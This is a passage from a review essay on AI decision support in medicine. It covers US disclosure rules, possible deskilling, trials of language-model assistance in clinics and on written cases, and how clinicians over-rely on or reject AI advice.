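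Clinicians in Toronto said they would keep using a tool if it repeatedly proved right about their own patients. Such experience is a weak guide when the disease is rare. In the screening programme, a clinician who sees all 1,000 scans can expect the system to miss two of the 20 cases, but a worse system that catches only 80% of cases would still miss two or fewer about one time in five. The clinician may also never hear of the missed cases, since nothing on the screen draws attention to them. The pathologists in Google's study made the same point when they objected more strongly to missed tumours than to false alarms, and the developers retuned the system in response.

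### The same questions about a language model

The 2019 interviews were about systems that do one task and give one kind of output. The questions clinicians asked then are harder to answer about a language model, which can be used for thousands of tasks.

The model's developers trained it mainly on text, so a clinician can't ask how many women over 80 were in the sample. The nearest equivalent is to ask which countries, journals and guidelines its answers reflect, as in the case of the child with a fever in Kenya. Error rates are also difficult to use, because a model's score on a set of examination questions is an average, and a doctor wants to know how it performs for the patient in front of them.

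A clinician who types a case into a chatbot knows what patient information it has, because the clinician supplied all of it. When the model is connected to the patient's record, it may have searched ten years of notes or only the latest letter, and the answer can read equally well either way. A list of the documents it used would partly solve this, but clinicians would still have to notice what was missing from the list.

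A model's fluent answer does not come with an error rate, so a clinician might ask the model how sure it is. Savage, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language model uncertainty proxies*, using questions of diagnosis and treatment and models that are now out of date. The models' stated confidence was generally too high. Asking a model the same question several times and checking how far the answers agreed was more informative. A busy clinician can do a rough version of this by asking twice. However, agreement does not protect against errors that the model makes every time, such as those caused by a source collection that leans towards one country's diseases.

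### What developers must disclose

Since January 2025, US rules have required some developers to answer many of these questions in writing. The rules come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which decides what health-record software must do to get federal certification. Hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes.

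If certified software offers a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), its users must have access to 31 facts about the tool, which ONC calls "source attributes". They include who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association, notes that the description must be in plain language and that a link to it is enough. Many people call this description a model card or label. The rule covers certified record software, so it does not require a label for a separate chatbot that a doctor opens on a phone.

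ONC is now abolishing the requirement. In December 2025 it proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes only 14, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. But it does eliminate the model cards, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026. From then on, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them, ideally in the purchase contract.

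According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the office reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance was expensive enough to discourage investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Most of the public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, rather than doctors treating patients.

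That few clinicians read the card at the bedside is weak evidence that they don't need the information. Google's pathologists had asked for facts much like those on the card, but could do little with them until someone turned them into advice about when to rely on the system. If a card gives a sensitivity of 90%, the clinician still has to find the base rate and do the arithmetic. Hospital staff can do that once for everyone, and they would also lose the most if the card disappeared.

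Whether the FDA reviews decision-support software as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check the basis for its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's device review, if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must use medical information, either about a patient or from other sources such as guidelines. It must support or advise a health professional. It must also enable that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations.

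Software that reads images fails the first condition, however good its explanations are. For other software, the last condition gives developers a reason to be open, because a product may reach the market without FDA review if clinicians can review the basis of its advice. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA recommended that developers describe the software's purpose, intended patients, logic, data and validation in plain language, and tell the user when relevant patient data are missing. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its position on software that offers a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense. The independent-review condition remains because it is part of a statute, which neither the FDA nor ONC can repeal. Nonalgorithmic argues that for many tools outside device review, the rule against discrimination is now the only federal protection.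 This is slightly overstated, because developers who use the exemption must still make the basis of the advice open to review, though the FDA doesn't check beforehand.

It is harder to say what counts as the basis of a recommendation. MYCIN could display the rule it had used, and a physician could disagree with it. A neural network's score comes from a calculation over perhaps millions of weights, which no clinician can usefully review. Its developer can describe the training data and test results, but these are the same for every patient and are grounds for trusting the system in general. Few such systems would meet the condition if it were read strictly. A looser reading would accept a good label, and the clinician would then rely on the system's record, much as doctors rely on a laboratory test without repeating the chemistry.

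Retrieval-based tools seem to fit the condition best because the clinician can open the cited sources. Doing so takes time, as the Lisbon searches showed, and a clinician who reads the sources behind every answer loses much of the speed that made the tool attractive. The legal condition depends on what the software is *intended* to enable, so a product can satisfy it even if hardly any of its users review anything.

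### Whether the skill survives

Both the label and the review condition assume that the clinician knows enough to disagree. Clinicians who use a system regularly might lose that knowledge, and the best-known evidence that they do comes from colonoscopy.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would otherwise turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Image-reading software can watch the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors perform without the boxes once they are used to having them.

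Four centres in Poland introduced the software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had its help. Budzyń's group compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

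In an accompanying comment in the journal, the gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The researchers suggested that doctors who are used to the software become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it.

But other things changed between the two periods. The doctors carried out 795 examinations in the first and 1,382 in the second, including 734 with the software. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that this rise in workload could have lowered detection by itself. The periods also fell in different seasons, and the study had no comparison group of centres that never had the software, so it can't show whether detection would have fallen that winter anyway.

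The results with the software make the cause of the fall even less clear. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with its help, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before it was introduced. If the software helps and nothing else had changed, the assisted rate should have been above 28.4%. Either doctors who had each done thousands of examinations lost so much skill within three months that the software made up only half of the loss, or something else, such as tiredness or a different mix of patients, caused part of the fall. The second explanation seems at least as likely. A convincing replication would follow the same doctors for longer, include centres without the software and keep the number of examinations steady.

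Even if the drop is real, it concerns one skill. The Polish study measured how well doctors search a moving image for growths unaided, which they need to do when the software is down and to catch what it misses when it is running. Deciding whether the thing inside a box is a growth requires recognition, a different skill. The study provides little evidence about whether doctors become worse at dismissing a box drawn around a bubble. If the detection rate fell because doctors stopped concentrating, it might also recover within weeks, whereas lost knowledge would take longer to rebuild.

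Trainees face a different risk. They may never acquire the skill at all, which Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) call "never-skilling" in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*. A study of experienced endoscopists can't show what happens to someone who has had AI support since the first day of training. Never-skilling could be the more serious problem, because the doctors with most to gain from a system are often those least able to judge it. In *Human Factors and Technological Characteristics Influencing the Interaction of Medical Professionals*, Knop, Weber and colleagues (2022) reviewed seven publications and found that less experienced physicians improved most with AI support, while experienced ones improved little or not at all.

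### Weed's case for forgetting

Lawrence Weed, an American physician who reorganised the medical record in the 1960s around a list of the patient's problems, thought that medicine asked doctors to remember far too much. He spent the later part of his career arguing that they should stop trying, most fully in *Medicine in Denial* (2011), written with his son Lincoln Weed.

On this view, good care requires matching many facts about a patient with a very large body of knowledge, which human memory can't do reliably. Doctors recall a few possibilities, often ones they have seen lately, and these determine which questions they ask and which tests they order. If a disease doesn't come to mind, no one collects the facts that would point to it, so it leaves no trace in the record. More education can't fix this, because the amount to remember grows faster than anyone can learn it. Software should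 therefore hold the knowledge and determine which facts to collect before the doctor applies judgement.

From the 1980s Weed built programs of this kind, which he called problem-knowledge couplers. For a given problem, such as headache, a coupler listed the questions, examinations and simple tests that the literature showed to be relevant. The patient and clinician entered the results, and the coupler displayed every cause that matched at least some of them, with the findings for and against each. The patient and clinician then made the choice themselves. Weed wanted medical schools to change accordingly and teach a core of behaviour instead of a core of knowledge. Students would learn to be thorough, reliable, analytical and efficient.

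On this view, much of what people call deskilling is no loss. A doctor who no longer knows 30 causes of a headache by heart has stopped using memory for a task it does badly. Doctors already look up doses that their predecessors memorised, and few people think them worse doctors for it. Weed's argument also explains why unnoticed information needs, which the interview studies could not count, are so hard to meet. Meeting them takes a system that prompts the doctor first, and most of the newer tools respond only to a question.

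Weed proposed to relieve doctors of recall, and he expected them to become better at observing and examining. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests a decline in those skills, not in recall, so it isn't really a counterexample. A coupler is no use if the person who fills it in can't feel an enlarged spleen. The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to, as long as doctors can give up recall and still keep their skill at observing and examining.

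It is not obvious that software can take over recall and leave observation to the doctor, because the two support each other. A doctor who remembers that a certain heart murmur goes with an infected valve is more likely to hear it. Recall also lets a doctor notice an omission. The physician in Kenya who sees that malaria is missing from the list is using the kind of knowledge that Weed would have moved into the software. Weed would answer that experts should find such a gap when they write and review the coupler, so that no doctor has to find it during a clinic.

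That answer is good for a coupler, because its contents are fixed and open to inspection. If malaria is missing, one expert can add it for every later patient. A language model writes a new list each time, and nobody reviews it before the clinician reads it. Weed's argument therefore supports software whose knowledge people can check better than it supports the tools most doctors now use. Clinicians using those tools still have to remember enough medicine to notice a missing diagnosis, at least where missing it would be dangerous.

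## Do clinicians decide better with the advice?

A clinician who can spot a system's mistakes may still decide no better with it than without it. To find out whether the advice helps, researchers have to compare clinicians who have it with clinicians who don't. For a long time, most researchers tested the system alone, against a list of right answers.

### From QMR to GPT-4

In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner and colleagues (1994) tested the commercial programs DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases from real patients, and the researchers entered each case in the program's own vocabulary. The correct diagnosis appeared on the program's list in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on a list were relevant, and the programs missed more than half of those the experts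 had thought reasonable. But each program also added about two diagnoses per case that the experts accepted as relevant and had not thought of. To benefit from these, a doctor would have to pick them out of a list of mostly irrelevant diagnoses.

*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) tested whether diagnostic programs helped doctors and medical students diagnose difficult cases. The 216 participants, from three academic medical centres, were divided equally among medical students, residents and senior physicians. Each worked through nine of 36 cases, listing possible diagnoses unaided and then again after consulting one of two programs, QMR or Iliad. The correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of the first lists and 45.4% of the second, or about one more correct list for every 17 cases. Students improved most. Some of the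 improvement may have come from thinking about each case twice, since the study had no comparison group that reconsidered cases without a program.

Research on language models began with the same kind of test. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians a set of written diagnostic cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works, and half had only the reference works. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of such trials, reports that the physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so it outperformed the physicians on these cases, but having access to it barely improved their scores.

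The same group's 2025 trial tested management decisions, meaning what to do next for a patient, and had a different result. The 92 physicians worked through five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. The results may differ because a diagnosis often depends on a single idea, which a doctor who already favours another diagnosis may dismiss, whereas a management plan has many parts and a model can easily supply a missing one.

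Sánchez concludes that AI has not improved open-ended diagnostic reasoning. The review is about diagnosis and excludes preprints, so this conclusion rests on the 2024 trial alone. That trial tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

### NOHARM: 101 physicians and a stronger model

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way) from written questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. The 2026 version adds a randomised test of 101 US physicians on the benchmark's 100 basic cases. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue treatment. A strong answer is to cancel that dose, bring in her oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergist. A weaker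 one is to go ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction.

To mark such answers, Wu's team asked eight language models for sensible and foolish actions in each case, and physicians reduced the results to 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three board-certified physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9. A doctor should recommend actions rated 7 or more and should not recommend those rated 3 or less. A mistake is more severe the further the action's rating is from the middle of the scale. It is mild at 7 or 3, moderate at 8 or 2, and severe at 9 or 1, and actions in these three groups carry weights of 1, 8 and 24.

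The final score combines two shares. *Precision* is the weighted share of the recommended actions that were appropriate, so it falls when a doctor recommends something harmful. *Recall* is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the doctor recommended, so it falls when the doctor leaves something out. The score, called a severity-weighted F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

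Take an invented case with four appropriate actions, one of severe weight, one moderate and two mild, for a total of 34 points.

| Plan | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the vital action | 10/10 (100%) | 10/34 (29%) | 45% |
| The vital action alone | 24/24 (100%) | 24/34 (71%) | 83% |
| The vital action and a harmful one of moderate weight | 24/32 (75%) | 24/34 (71%) | 73% |

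A doctor who does only the one thing that matters scores higher than one who does only the other three. Wu's team chose the weights because small changes to them left the ranking of the systems stable, not because they measure how much worse one harm is than another.

The 101 physicians were generalists, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions, for a total of 606 responses. In the first condition they could use internet searches and reference works but no AI. In the second they had a chat window to GPT-5.4, which was the strongest model in the team's tests in April 2026. In the third they could use anything they liked. A language model marked the plans, and its marks matched physicians' marks about as closely as different physicians' marks matched each other.

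The physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not, although Wu's team calls the gains modest. The difference was larger between responses for which physicians used AI and those for which they did not. That comparison is weaker evidence because physicians chose when to use AI and may have chosen cases that suited it.

Even with help, the physicians scored below many AI systems working alone. In the 222 cases where a physician wrote to the assistant, the average was 1.8 messages, and physicians who sent more did no better. The transcripts suggest that the low scores were partly due to physicians often leaving out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had proposed. Physicians also had good ideas that the model did not propose. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding all of the model's suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores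 than either the physicians or the model achieved.

This doesn't mean that doctors should accept every suggestion. The raters considered only medical harm to the patient, so they ignored the money and specialist time that an extra test would use. The marking program often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions were of counselling and follow-up, which an experienced doctor may take for granted. The list of actions came from language models, so a doctor's good idea earned no credit if it wasn't on the list. All of this favours long, explicit plans, which language models write more readily than busy doctors do. Still, the gap is unlikely to be only a matter of style, because the score gives by far the most weight to actions that three specialists agreed it would be dangerous to omit.

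The systems also made dangerous errors when working alone. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and most of these errors were omissions. Wu's team also scored an imaginary doctor who did nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. They use this figure to argue that an imperfect system should be compared with the care a patient would otherwise get, which may be a long wait for a specialist.

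### What a written case leaves out

In all these trials, somebody had already collected the facts. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman of 41 who reports a headache that began the day before. She doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. A written case would normally include that detail, and both doctors and models would recognise what it meant, but in a clinic somebody has to ask for it. A trial with written cases can therefore show that advice improves reasoning from given facts, but not that it helps clinicians obtain them.

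Written cases also can't show what would happen to a patient after a decision. She might refuse the test, stop taking the tablets or recover without treatment. The harms in NOHARM are specialists' estimates of what could follow from a plan. The physicians knew they were in a study and had no other patients waiting. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, note that benchmarks often test a single moment, whereas each step in clinical work depends on the last.

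Stronger evidence is still scarce. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of medical language models up to late 2025, of which only nineteen were prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health is a network of private clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a year's internship, treat patients of every age. During a visit, its decision-support system, AI Consult, sends the notes so far to a language model, GPT-4o, each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the history or the diagnosis. The clinician, who makes every decision, gets back a green tick, a yellow bell they can open or ignore, or a red pop-up they must acknowledge before continuing.

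*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to clinicians who did not, 39,849 in all. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. It prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. When staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Several of the study's authors work for OpenAI, which makes the model.

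Part of this improvement may be in what clinicians recorded rather than in what they did, because AI Consult comments on the notes and the reviewers judged care by the notes. The largest improvement was a 32% reduction in history-taking errors. If a clinician asks about a cough but doesn't write down the answer, a reviewer can't tell whether they asked.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), reports a randomised trial in the same network that measured patient outcomes. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

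After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the estimate reverses to favour the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). It probably reversed because the two groups were unevenly spread over the clinics. At one clinic 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted estimate corresponds to about five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Five fewer would be a substantial improvement, since only about 20 patients per 1,000 had a treatment failure, but the trial neither establishes that improvement nor rules it out.

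Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and judged the notes better with the tool. The odds that the recorded treatment plan was appropriate were 1.7 times as high, and the figure for the diagnosis was similar.

Agweyu's team give three possible reasons why better plans did not lead to clearly better results for patients: treatment failures were rarer than they had expected, Penda's care was already good by local standards, and 14 days may have been too short. Most of the patients had infections or fevers, many of which pass regardless of the clinician's plan. Korom's figures fit this explanation, because errors were far more common than treatment failures, so most errors can't have led to a failure within two weeks.

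The other explanation is that care changed less than the notes did. When Agweyu and colleagues looked at particular decisions, they found little sign of improvement. Clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed, against 5.5% without it, and gave antibiotics correctly to feverish patients about as often as clinicians without it. Only 285 adults across both groups received a new diagnosis of high blood pressure, and the antibiotic comparison covered only 315 patients, so both comparisons may have been too small to detect a real effect. Prescribing did change in some way, since spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the language model cost about four cents. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the trial can't show how much each contributed.

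A trial of this size also provides little evidence about rare, serious cases. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with her discovery of a heart murmur in an infant. She believes she would otherwise have sent the child home, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Finding one such case may matter more than making many small improvements to treatment plans, but it would hardly change an average over thousands of patients. In the trial, 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or were admitted to hospital. Agweyu's team estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

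### Judges who had met the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) separated the quality of the notes from the quality of the decisions more directly, in a study of 21 community health workers in Kano, Nigeria. These workers have a three-year diploma and less training in diagnosis than a doctor. A health worker saw each of 660 patients, wrote a plan, received comments on it from a language model, and revised it. A clinic physician then examined the same patient from scratch, provided the actual treatment, and afterwards compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

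The health workers used the advice to change prescriptions for 54% of patients and diagnoses for 41%. After 95% of visits, they reported that the model had helped them give better care.

The physicians saw little difference between the original and revised plans. They found an error in 64% of the original plans and almost as often in the revised ones. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell from 38% to about 36%, while the number of tests they thought useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. The laboratory results were also mixed. With the model's comments, the health workers ordered fewer needless malaria tests but more needless tests for urinary infection and anaemia, and they identified no more of the patients who had one of the three conditions.

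For 59 of the patients, academic doctors who had never met them also read the notes. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 47% of the revised ones, a drop of 16 percentage points. The clinic's physicians found a drop of 4 points for the same patients, which could easily be chance. The researchers had picked these patients because the clinic's physicians had judged their plans especially harmful or especially changed, so the figures don't describe the whole group. But they do show that qualified doctors can compare the same plans and disagree about whether the advice helped.

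The treating physicians were not necessarily right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academic doctors had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. The treating physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that they would keep to a demanding treatment. Following the patients for some years would be one way to decide who was right, but that was not possible in this study because the patients received the treating physicians' plans.

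### Breast screening

The largest trial to measure an outcome beyond the clinician's decision comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to this routine or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The two groups therefore differed in how many radiologists read a mammogram, as well as in whether the radiologists had advice.

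Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez reports that in an earlier analysis of the trial, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference of 12%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers's team designed the trial to check that screening with fewer readings would not lead to many more interval cancers, and set the limit at 20% more. Even an 18% increase would be within that limit. The result supports the claim that AI can save radiologists' time without a large rise in interval cancers, and is weaker evidence that AI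 prevents them.

The sensitivity figures need some care too. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual routine. Adding the interval cancers to each figure gives the total number of cancers, and so the sensitivity:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%, and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%

Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening, so most of the additional cancers would apparently not have come to light by then. Some may have been dangerous tumours caught years early. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Finding either kind raises the sensitivity. It is encouraging that the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones, but the trial did not measure deaths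 from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

### Why the results differ

The task explains part of the difference. A radiologist at a screening clinic has one question to answer, and the software analyses the same image. Colonoscopy is similar. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in more patients when software marked them on the screen. The rates were 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it in the first trial, and 29.1% and 20.3% in the second. The additional growths in the first trial were mostly small, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later got cancer.

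In general practice the software has only the information that the clinician has asked for and written down. If a health worker in Kano didn't ask about a symptom, the model had to comment without it. Abaluck and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving the model the symptoms a physician had recorded for the same patient. Its comments improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians', so missing information was only part of the problem.

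Whether clinicians have to ask for the advice also matters. In the first version of AI Consult, they had to click a button, which they did in only about 60% of visits. Penda's staff then rebuilt the software to run automatically. They found that when it waited until the patient was leaving for the laboratory or pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. The gains in Korom's study also grew once Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. In NOHARM, by contrast, physicians with a chat window often wrote one message or none.

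Giving advice automatically brings it to more decisions but doesn't improve the advice itself. In the Nairobi trial, comments appeared unrequested, and in Kano, the study required health workers to submit every plan for comment. Neither study found a clear gain beyond the notes. No trial described here randomly assigned clinicians to automatic or on-request advice while keeping everything else the same, so the effect of this choice is still partly a guess.

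Less experienced users have more to gain from advice, which fits the students' results in 1999, but they are also less able to tell which advice to take. The model in Kano made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. The health workers followed roughly a third of all the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Choosing almost at random from such advice leaves a plan about as close to the physician's as it was before. The physicians in NOHARM had better advice and far more training, but they lost much of the benefit by leaving out good suggestions. The next section covers why clinicians reject right advice and follow wrong advice.

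The choice of outcome probably matters as much as any of these. In both Nairobi and Kano, the tool looked clearly helpful to experts who read the notes, but much less helpful by other measures. The tool, clinicians and task were the same in each setting, so neither the task nor the users' training can explain the difference. The more favourable figures for language models, including Korom's 16%, mostly come from judgements of written records or plans.

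The same caution applies to the gap between assisted physicians and systems working alone. GPT-4's 92% and the NOHARM scores measure written answers to written cases. The systems did not have to examine the patient, take the history or persuade anyone to take medication, and the scores did not measure physicians' skill at these tasks.

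## When do clinicians follow wrong advice or reject right advice?

The health workers in Kano and the physicians in NOHARM both had trouble choosing which of a model's suggestions to take. A clinician using an imperfect system can follow wrong advice or reject right advice. Clinicians often follow wrong advice because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Appropriate reliance* means avoiding both errors. Average accuracy is a poor guide to it, because clinicians who correct many of their mistakes with a system's help may also abandon some right answers because of it.

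### Two measures of reliance

Researchers measure the two errors separately by having clinicians answer alone, then again after seeing the system's advice. They count only the cases where either the clinician's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. *Relative AI reliance* is how often clinicians who were wrong adopt right advice. *Relative self-reliance* is how often clinicians who were right resist wrong advice. Ideally, both would be 100%. A doctor who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and a doctor who ignores all advice scores the reverse.

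In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used these measures to test CORA, a retrieval-based tool they had built for dermatology. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers and changing 23 right answers to wrong ones.

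| Physician's first answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 decisions | 48 decisions: physicians kept 31 answers and gave up 17 |
| Wrong | 171 decisions: physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 and not in 61 | 44 decisions |

Physicians adopted CORA's right advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted its wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%). The 17 cases in which they did not resist wrong advice account for all but six of the 23 overturned answers. In those six, physicians apparently dropped a right answer that CORA had also given.

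The two rates are almost equal, but the physicians lost 61 correct answers by rejecting right advice and 17 by following wrong advice. If they had adopted CORA's answer every time, they would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), more than they got right using their own judgement. Good judgement could still have improved on CORA's answers, because if the physicians had always chosen correctly between their own answer and CORA's, they would have been right in 692 decisions (94%).

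These counts treat all mistakes as equally serious, which they aren't in a clinic. Chanda's group also used only questions for which CORA's searches had found enough relevant material. The study had no comparison group of physicians who reconsidered their answers without CORA, so some of the 110 corrections may have come from a second look rather than from CORA's advice.

Dermatologists in Germany were much more reluctant to change their minds. For *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 of them to judge from images whether skin lesions were benign or malignant, before and after seeing a system's advice. The dermatologists adopted the advice in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where it was right and their first answer was wrong, and kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%)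 where they were right and the advice was wrong.

The German dermatologists gave up 14% of their right answers after wrong advice and only 10% of their wrong answers after right advice, so although they were cautious, they did little to distinguish good advice from bad. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point. They had an average of 15 years' experience, and the more experienced among them relied on the advice less. CORA's users had passages to read, while the dermatologists judged images, which is a large part of their ordinary work. Any of these differences could explain why one group accepted so much more advice than the other.

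### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

Whether physicians followed CORA's answers depended heavily on whether they thought the passages it cited supported them. When CORA was right, physicians who had been wrong adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought at least one passage supported it, and in 34% if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought no passage supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if they thought at least one did.

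A cited passage can cover the right disease and drug but lack the fact that would settle the question. Chanda and colleagues suggest that such a citation may be more dangerous than none at all, because it makes the answer look verifiable. The independent-review condition in US law rests on the hope that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will catch its errors. The physicians in this study had to assess every passage, which few would do in a busy clinic, and they still gave up 15 right answers out of 23.

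The samples are small, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide: 17% to 53% for the 34.8%, and 79% to 100% for the 92%. The gap is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. It is also an association, since nobody assigned good or bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely both to see support for CORA's and to switch. To find out whether the citation itself leads physicians to accept a wrong answer, researchers would have to show the same wrong answer to some physicians with a passage that merely matches the topic and to others with no passage.

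### Experiments with planted errors

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors of *commission*, in which people adopt a wrong output, from errors of *omission*, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Experiments in medicine mostly test commission, which is easier to set up because researchers can plant wrong advice and see who follows it.

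Wrong advice can greatly reduce clinicians' accuracy. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

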